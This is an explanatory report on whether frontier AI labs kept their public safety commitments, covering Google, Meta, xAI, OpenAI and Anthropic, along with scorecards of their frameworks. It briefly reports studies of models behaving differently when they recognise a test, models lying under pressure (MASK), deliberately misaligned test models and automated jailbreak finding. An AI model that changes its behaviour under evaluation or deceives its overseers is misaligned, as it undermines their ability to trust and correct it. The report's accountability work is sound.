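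Google's reply addresses whether it tested the model, but not the complaint that people were using it before they could read the results. It is fairer to count the promise as missed, even though the White House text set no deadline and Google could argue that a late report still counted. The promise called for a report when there was a significant public release, and that had happened. If calling a model "experimental" suspended the duty, a company could offer it to millions of people and put off the report for as long as it kept the label.

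### Deep Think and the weapons threshold

Google DeepMind faced a harder case that summer with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that follows several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported that the model had enough knowledge of some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold. The company needed more study to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level. Under version 2.0, a model reached that level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so make a mass-casualty attack substantially easier.

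Google released the model without waiting for the answer, but with extra safeguards. It monitored use for serious abuse, limited or closed abusive accounts, and had testers try to break its protections. In an internal safety case, it concluded that the safeguards dealt with the risks it had found. Its security already matched level 2, the level its framework gave for this threshold.

This was the right response to the uncertainty, and the commitment counts as upheld. Anthropic had done much the same ten weeks earlier with Claude Opus 4. Google did not publish the safety case or the details of the threats it had considered, so outsiders could see that it had followed the procedure but could not check its conclusion.

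On 22 September Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework, which changed the weapons threshold and, the company said, "sharpened" its definitions. The old threshold concerned what a person could do with the model. A model now reaches the threshold if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm also depends on how many people are likely to try an attack and how often they would succeed, so a model could make an attack much easier without crossing the threshold if Google thought few people would attempt one. The new wording is broader in one respect, because it includes attackers with medium resources.

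The new definition soon affected a result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, said that Gemini 3 Pro, the company's next leading model, had not set off even the alert for weapons. Yet the model did notably better than Deep Think on a set of questions about cloning DNA, and about equally well on a set about fixing problems in virology experiments. Google DeepMind added that further analysis had shown that Deep Think was below the critical level after all.

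Google DeepMind had evidence that Gemini 3 Pro posed little danger. Experts who tried to get help with attacks found that the model mostly saved time and left out necessary detail. Outside testers found that it was of minimal use to people with less technical training and sometimes made them do worse. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with either AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. But it changed the threshold's definition while gathering better evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the model's lower rating. The company loosened the threshold openly, and it kept its weapons safeguards in place even though Gemini 3 Pro had not set off the alert.

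### A hacking alert and a restricted release

Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the early warning for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded as intended, with safeguards and more frequent testing. Deep Think then solved 4 of the 12 hard problems in the company's main hacking test, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. By then the company had a harder set of 13 problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

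A lab needs harder problems once a model solves nearly all the old ones. But the framework doesn't set a score at which a model reaches the critical level for hacking. If a later model solves most of the 13 new problems, the company can decide either that the model has reached that level or that the test has again become too easy.

By autumn 2026, the hacking ability of Google's models was affecting how the company released them. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model went first to selected cyber defenders through Google's Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software used by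 hospitals worldwide.

The framework allows this kind of release whether or not the model has reached the critical level for hacking. If Argon was below that level, Google held it back voluntarily, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. If Argon had reached it, restricting access was one way the framework allows Google to reduce the risk. Google gave up some early sales, though cybersecurity professionals may also be good first customers.

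Google's thresholds for AI research, for which it recommends its highest security levels (3 and 4), have probably never been tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work "are getting automated". A model reaches the lower threshold only after people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google could therefore work with a less protected model for months before finding out that it needed level 3 security.

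A Russian news report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), said in August that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, would move in September from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles public policy and government relations. This doesn't break a promise, because the framework doesn't name a team. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind had said that its Responsibility and Safety Council decided on releases, but version 3.1 of the framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The move could make the assessors more independent of the engineers who want to release a model. But their new department's job includes protecting Google's standing with governments, so it may not welcome a finding that a product is dangerous.

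### Meta's promise to stop development

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it still released the weights of its leading models for anyone to download. The framework sorted models by how much they could contribute to catastrophic cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks. A model was high risk if it would give an attacker significant help, and Meta promised not to release such a model. A model was critical risk if it would uniquely enable an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk enough for the kind of release it planned. In that case, Meta promised to stop development and limit access to a small number of experts.

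Events since then have changed what this promise covers:

- *April 2025.* Meta released two Llama 4 models with open weights.
- *8 April 2026.* It launched Muse Spark, a closed model that people use through Meta's own services, and replaced the framework with a new one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.
- *28 April 2026.* This is the date on its safety report for Muse Spark.

The switch to closed models matters because the critical level depended on how Meta planned to release a model. Suppose a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, but Meta had trained it to refuse. If Meta published the weights, an expert could remove the refusals within days, and Meta could not fix or recall the copies. If Meta kept the weights private, it could block requests, watch for suspicious users and close accounts. The same model could therefore be critical if Meta planned to publish the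 weights but not if it planned to keep them private.

So Meta became less likely to have to stop development, even though it hadn't changed its promise. This partly reflects a real gain in safety, because its safeguards now have a chance of working. But Meta also has to protect the weights from theft, which was a smaller concern when it published them. And if it later publishes the weights of a model it judged safe as a closed product, it will need to reassess the danger.

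In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", its own assistant. That finding covers only that use, so it would not justify publishing the model's weights. The report also describes a follow-up study, apparently of whether Muse Spark acted differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Meta found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, but said that none of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to launch.

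Fortune reported that Meta said it had evaluated Muse Spark extensively before the launch. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on launch day, presented the safety report along with the new framework. Unless Meta had an earlier version of the report ready, people used the model for 20 days before they could read the evidence. Google took about as long to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

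Meta openly replaced its old framework with one that it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" and described as broader. The promise to stop development was never tested, even when Meta released Llama 4 and Muse Spark, because the company does not appear to have announced that any model had reached the critical level. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* still refers to the company's "growing ecosystem of open models". If Meta returns to publishing the weights of its best models, the limits on release will matter more.

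### xAI's missed deadline

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It produced only a draft, which applied to future models that it had not yet begun to develop. What followed was a series of late documents:

- *10 February 2025.* xAI published the draft and promised a revised version within three months.
- *10 May.* The deadline passed without one, as the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out.
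- *9 July.* xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly.
- *20 August.* It published its Risk Management Framework, along with a model card for Grok 4.
- *19 September.* It published a card for Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version.
- *7 April 2026.* It published a card for Grok 4.20, which it had assessed under a document with a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

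xAI clearly broke a promise by missing the deadline. It had set the date itself and only needed to finish a document. Because of the delay, xAI had no completed framework when it released Grok 4 two months after the deadline. Grok 4 was one of the strongest models in the world, and Google DeepMind was already using it as a comparison in the card for Deep Think.

xAI broke no promise with a date attached when it released Grok 4 without a report. It had not made the 2023 White House commitments, and its draft framework did not clearly cover the model. At Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its framework, but it had not yet finished one. The release still fell short of what other labs had led people to expect. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published six weeks later, reports on versions "now available to our customers".

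xAI's August framework differed from those of the other labs. It set numerical limits on how a model behaves, and xAI was to check them before release however capable the model was. For example, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for help with restricted subjects such as biological weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

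Numbers like these make it easier to tell whether a company has followed its rules, but the bar they set can be very low. A model that lies in 49 percent of such tests would pass. The limit on dangerous requests also measures only whether the model refuses, and OpenAI had stopped relying on scores measured after safeguards because of that same weakness.

xAI's reporting did improve after August. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that it had evaluated the model before release, using a nearly final version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes the August framework among the twelve it compares. By April 2026 xAI was also testing for harmful manipulation and separating what a model is able to do from how it tends to behave.

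According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company ran its April tests with a single agent unless it stated otherwise. People can also use Grok 4.20 in a mode where several agents work together. They can divide up a long task and check each other's work, so the mode that xAI tested less may be the more capable one. xAI does not appear to have announced that any model exceeded the company's limits, so it has never had to show whether it would hold back a finished model that failed.

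## What became of promised compute, staff and research programmes?

Outsiders noticed when xAI missed its deadline and released Grok 4 without a report, because deadlines and product launches are public. Promises about safety research are harder to track. They don't depend on a model gaining a dangerous ability, and a lab that gives its safety researchers fewer chips than it promised doesn't have to tell anyone. Most information about the most prominent case comes from people who left the company or spoke to reporters anonymously.

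### Superalignment and the 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. They would count the problem as solved once their evidence and arguments had convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

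The usual ways of training a model to behave well depend on people judging its answers, which stops working when people can no longer follow what the model does. The team therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To check that they could trust it, they planned to use AI systems to help judge tasks too hard for people, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and its internal causes. They also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect the misalignment.

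OpenAI worded its pledge of computing power in two ways in the same announcement. It first said it was starting a new team and dedicating 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Later, it said it would dedicate the 20 percent "over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment and that it expected many teams to contribute.

OpenAI never settled what its promise of computing power for safety research meant in practice. One person familiar with the team told the reporter Jeremy Kahn that nobody had explained whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until a large allocation in the fourth year. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the promise to what OpenAI had in July 2023. A lab could keep such a promise while safety researchers' share of its computing power fell. For example, if a lab has 100 units in the first year, triples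 its total each year, and gives safety researchers 5 units a year, their share falls from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent by the fourth year.

The team does not seem to have received even that much. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI set budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

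Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the five are right, the pledge depended heavily on Sutskever's standing inside the company.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. That is a defensible research strategy, but they announced it after the team had collapsed and cited no result that had changed their minds.

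That summer, several senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it still planned to honour the pledge (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it did, and that it had always meant the 20 percent for safety work across the whole company. NDTV reported that Altman repeated this publicly.

In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised the computing power for one problem, superintelligence alignment. OpenAI was right that the announcement also mentioned many teams, but it had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on misuse, bias and the safety of current products. By 2024 it apparently counted all of those efforts towards the promise. Under the new wording, OpenAI might even count the costly monitoring it introduced in 2026, which is useful safety work but also part of the cost of running a product.

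OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of how much it has spent. The four years end in July 2027, so it could still argue that most of the computing power is to come. But it did not meet the pledge for the team it announced at the same time. When OpenAI later restated the pledge, it silently revised it by presenting a broader purpose as what it had meant all along.

### The automated researcher, without the team

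OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher but changed its purpose. In autumn 2025 its new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI capable of intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements".

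OpenAI defined an "intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its AI agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day that its researchers worked. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result itself, as Anthropic did with its jailbreak-finding system.

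OpenAI's 2023 plan was to automate alignment research specifically, so that safety work could keep up with stronger models. The 2026 goal is a system that advances both "deep learning and alignment". OpenAI argues that such a system can also work as an alignment researcher. It can, but whether it does depends on how much of its time and computing power the company assigns to alignment, which the 20 percent pledge was supposed to settle. OpenAI's figures sort the agents' work by type of task, such as writing code or monitoring experiments, and do not separate safety research from work to make models more capable.

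A safety team without a fixed allocation of computing power also has to compete for it with other projects, and labs quickly reassign whatever is unreserved. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week, in the training runs OpenAI analysed. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models.

OpenAI's goal of solving alignment by July 2027 looks out of reach, though the company does not seem to have formally withdrawn it. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself while remaining aligned. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Pachocki's warning that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

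Other labs have also taken up the idea. Anthropic has built automated alignment researchers that search the literature, propose a fix for one kind of misbehaviour, train a model for about half an hour on a single chip and try again. It gave them problems where a benchmark can measure whether the fix works, because people might not notice an automated researcher's mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise. The Superalignment team had set out to tackle those harder tasks.

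### What happened to OpenAI's later safety teams

After Superalignment, OpenAI broke up or reorganised several other groups:

- *AGI Readiness.* OpenAI dissolved this group, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people, in October 2024.
- *Mission Alignment.* OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that its seven employees had moved to other teams. OpenAI called the group "a support function", according to Data Phoenix, so its loss matters less for safety research than its name suggests.
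- *Preparedness.* According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

OpenAI and the newspaper both described the preparedness team's work as divided by subject, but they disagree about whether what remains is still a team. OpenAI told Constantin that it had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, adds that the team's former head would now study the effects of self-improving AI.

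CTech quoted Brockman defending the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, had considered a similar case for moving the Superalignment researchers into the wider research group in 2024, but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. People who work beside the engineers building a model can find problems earlier than a separate group that sees it when it is nearly finished.

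OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams no longer exist, but Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that other teams were doing some of their work. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a news item on the testimony, lists groups for alignment, safeguards and investigations, among others. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* says that one alignment team's systems monitor the company's largest reinforcement learning runs for misbehaviour.

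But reorganisation makes a resource pledge almost impossible to check. While Superalignment existed, its members could compare their budget with the promised 20 percent and knew when it fell short. Once many teams share the work, no one outside the leadership can add up the total.

### Two changes of direction

A lab should be able to drop a line of research that isn't working. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, dropped its work on sparse autoencoders, in which it had invested heavily. These tools split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, in the hope that each one stands for something a person can name.

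The team tested the autoencoders' features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. A much simpler method, a classifier fitted directly to the model's internal activity, worked almost perfectly. Detectors built on the autoencoders' features did worse, especially on unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team published these negative results and gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it still thought they could help researchers explore a model without knowing in advance what to look for.

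One task is not enough to judge whether a whole method is worthwhile. Other researchers could disagree with the team because it had described the test, the rival method and the results. The team had also promised no date or budget, so it had less to explain than OpenAI did.

Anthropic's change of direction on releasing leading models is much harder to trace. In a March 2023 essay on its core views, the company wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in the field. It had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. But the company argued that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and it did not promise in the essay to stay behind its rivals.

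In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than competing models on most common benchmarks. Some people who had spoken with Amodei had expected Anthropic to hold back such a model. The writer Gwern Branwen said a conversation in October 2022 had left the impression that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones until a competitor had gone further. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reported a similar understanding.

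Both accounts are recollections of private conversations, and they describe an impression, which is weaker than a promise. Still, they agree and fit what Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. Amodei may have described the policy accurately and changed it later. If so, the company had a reasonable case for changing course, because holding back a chatbot did much less to slow the field once ChatGPT had set off a race at the end of 2022. But it does not appear to have made that case publicly before the release. Anthropic never published the policy, so it broke no written commitment, and people who had joined or supported the company partly because of the policy had no text to hold it to.

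### Amodei's target for interpretability

In April 2025 Amodei set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He did not say whether he meant the start or end of that year, so the deadline may be weeks away or a little over a year away.

In its latest statement on these methods, in October 2026, Anthropic wrote that they had become an important part of how it checks its models' alignment and that all recent system cards included evidence from them. It did not say how reliable they are. Nobody can directly measure whether a method finds *most* problems, since the problems it misses may stay unknown. The closest available test is to build models with hidden faults and see how many the method finds. Anthropic has run such exercises, but fewer or less thorough ones than it planned.

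### Anthropic's Roadmap, goal by goal

In the Frontier Safety Roadmap that came with version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes its dated public goals as a "forcing function" that helps its departments work together. When the company finishes or substantially changes a goal, it also publishes the old wording, often with a statement of how confident it had been. OpenAI offered nothing like this for its 20 percent compute pledge. The table is based on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

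| Goal | Original target | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Met by 2 April |
| Analyse how long to keep customers' data, then set new goals | 1 April 2026 | High | Analysis finished 29 March; no new goal |
| List the parts of an extremely secure research environment and estimate costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Not stated | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
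| Build a prototype that proves which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Not stated | Prototype built; "provable" dropped from the name |
| Publish ambitious proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Not stated | Declared met on 8 July |
| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, but high for alignment assessments without interpretability | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
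| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions from its bug bounties on biological weapons, against three generations of the classifiers that block such requests. Across the 24 combinations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The comparison left out chemical weapons, which the original goal had also covered. Anthropic has promised a fuller account that would let outsiders judge the method.

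Anthropic kept the detailed version of its data goal but fell short of the summary. In the summary, it said it would complete an analysis and set new roadmap goals based on it. In the details, it allowed itself to announce within six weeks that it would set none, and in May it did so. It explained that it was starting a major project on data retention and that other internal processes would keep the project on schedule without a public date. That may be true, but the reason for having a roadmap was that public dates help.

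Anthropic had better reasons for postponing the secure research environment. Ten days before the deadline, it announced that it was moving the resources to a broader programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had tried out parts of such an environment and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Doing the postponed work seems to have made the company more optimistic about a costly safeguard. But it had paid little attention to physical security, which the project was also meant to cover.

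Anthropic records even small corrections to the roadmap, so readers can tell a mistake from a change of plan. In the May text, Anthropic (2026) gave one security deadline as 15 September, and in July it logged this as a typing error for 30 September.

### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

Claude's constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its models to behave. The alignment goal had several parts, and Anthropic did not treat them alike:

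- It kept the public text up to date. In July it had reworded the deadline for this, so that the 90 days run from the use of a model trained on a new version and not from any relevant internal update. It called this a clarification, but it can give the company more time.
- It ran a check on a sample of its training data and found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching. It stopped doing this routinely, and a later check again found nothing.
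- It made interpretability a regular part of its alignment assessments.
- It tested its arguments for the models' alignment by using deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

In February, Anthropic was moderately confident that it would keep the constitution up to date and check its training data. It was highly confident about the alignment assessments, except for the use of interpretability. There it was moderately confident, and feared that the techniques might take longer than a release schedule allowed. Interpretability went better than it had feared. Anthropic fell short in testing its own arguments, about which it had been highly confident, though it had said in February that it would need to do more of this testing before it could call it thorough.

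Anthropic's roadmap has had no dated alignment goal since 19 October. The company says it is considering which goals work best for alignment and will publish more about its thinking. It has kept only the promise to update the public constitution. Three weeks after 19 October, it declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It still says in the roadmap that it expects to have accomplished most of its goals, including consistent alignment audits, by the time AI can automate such research.

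On 30 November Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects, so the gap in the roadmap does not mean that alignment work stopped. But outsiders now have no target against which to measure what those staff achieve.

The remaining goals will take longer to judge. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants AI to investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help. By the same date, it wants complete records of its critical development work that AI can search for threats. By July, it aims to finish "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It added the physical security of data centres to that list in October. Two new policy goals are due on 15 December and 15 January. Anthropic can meet the second, on the pace of AI development, by publishing a proposal or explaining why it decided not to.

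### When is a change of plan an abandonment?

A lab can justify almost any change by saying it has learned something, so it helps to ask whether any finding could have led it to continue. Google DeepMind would have had reason to continue if the autoencoders had outperformed the simpler method. Anthropic's check of its training data could also have found problems, which would have made dropping the check hard to defend. But Anthropic designed the check to find serious conflicts with the constitution that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result cannot rule out subtler ones.

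It also matters where the freed resources went. Anthropic moved people from one security project to another and named both projects. OpenAI refused its Superalignment team chips and did not say publicly what it used those chips for instead. By the time OpenAI explained its new approach to safety, the people who had made the original plan no longer worked there.

Anthropic's incomplete testing with misaligned models falls between these cases. The company admitted the shortfall, which OpenAI has not done for its pledge, but it reported no finding that made the remaining tests unnecessary. Anthropic had promised to try not to weaken goals merely because it could not meet them, and it has not said whether it did so here.

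## What do systematic counts of kept and broken commitments show?

Episodes from a handful of labs can mislead because the dramatic ones get most of the attention. Several groups have instead scored many companies against one list of criteria. Some scored the companies' actions, others scored their written policies, and one researcher counted the changes that companies made without telling readers. None of them counted how often labs kept an if-then commitment once its condition was met.

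### Conduct on the White House commitments

For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 signatories on them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

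The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which does not match its own breakdown.) Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which is a weaker finding than a broken promise. The companies had not promised to publish how they guard their weights, and they have good reasons to keep some details secret. But for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more.

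The high scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking, but half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but doing so also promotes the models. OpenAI ranked first, even though the study covers the year it disbanded its Superalignment team. Its pledge of computing power to that team was not one of the White House commitments, so it did not affect the score. However, OpenAI did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection earned.

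The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, but the type of company probably explains more of this gap than the date of signing does. Six of the seven early signatories made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average of the later group. Several later signatories also build few models of their own, so promises about model weights were a poor fit for them.

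### Scoring what the frameworks say

The simplest check on the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a framework at all, which METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks. By late 2025, twenty companies had signed the commitments and twelve of them had published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

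Such a list is hard to dispute, but a thin or late document counts the same as a good one. xAI is among the twelve, although it had only a draft when the deadline passed. METR also compares what the twelve frameworks contain, most recently in December 2025, but gives no scores, so readers must decide which clauses matter.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored AI companies' safety frameworks. They gave each framework between 0 and 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34 percent overall, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8, and the median was 18.

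These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. But a company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could at least write stricter commitments.

The study's main weakness is that Stelling and colleagues scored promises without checking whether companies kept them or whether the promised tests were any good. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. The researchers suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24 percent. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

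### Grading companies as a whole

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, including answers to its own questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

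| Company | Conduct on White House commitments, to December 2024 | Text of safety framework, 2025 | Overall grade, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column, in varying order. Meta's framework text scores slightly higher than Google's because Meta published concrete threat scenarios, while Google used more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute's experts, who also considered research, testing and harm to users, put Google well ahead of Meta.

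The index is a poor guide to whether companies keep promises, although the institute released the previous edition under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The experts grade by their own idea of good practice, and a company can lose marks over military contracts or lawsuits unrelated to its safety plan. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much weight each expert gave to a broken promise.

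The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, a finding Axios reported under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet Anthropic's grade stayed at C+ from the winter edition to the summer one, although the company had given up its duty to pause in between. The evidence also ends two months before OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training.

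### Counting silent revisions

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every version he could find of the twelve frameworks and compared successive versions commitment by commitment. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

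Labs sometimes disclosed a change only partly. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve. In its change log, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but doesn't say whether the cadence became faster or slower.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
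| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |

Companies did not mention 30 percent of the changes at all. Zhu's headline figure is 64 percent because it also counts partly announced changes as silent, but the 30 percent is closer to what most people would call a silent revision. Not all of these changes were bad news, since 151 of the 392 were new commitments. But the companies also left out 61 cases in which they had weakened, removed or relocated an old one. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Version 2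 leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve items in the change log.

xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, which together contain 88 material changes. In the latest, in June 2026, it dropped its lenient but easily checked limit on how often a model may lie in the MASK test.

Zhu also found nine cases in which companies replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but Meta's was more serious. Its framework had covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. In a copy that Zhu dates to 28 March 2025, the words "match or" are gone, so the framework no longer covers a model that only equals the best. Meta released Llama 4 the following month, though that doesn't prove the two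 were connected. Because the version number hadn't changed, a reader with the earlier copy would have had no reason to look for a new one.

Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Where companies gave an account of their changes, they did not fully announce 70 percent of these, compared with 52 percent of the changes that made a commitment stricter. They left out 33 percent of the first group entirely, and 30 percent of the second. So companies seem to be vaguer about changes that weakened, removed or moved commitments, but only slightly more likely to leave them out.

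Marked-up comparisons solve most of the problem because they show every edit. Anthropic has published them for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. The announcement of version 3.0 left out several changes, including that Anthropic had ended its promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.
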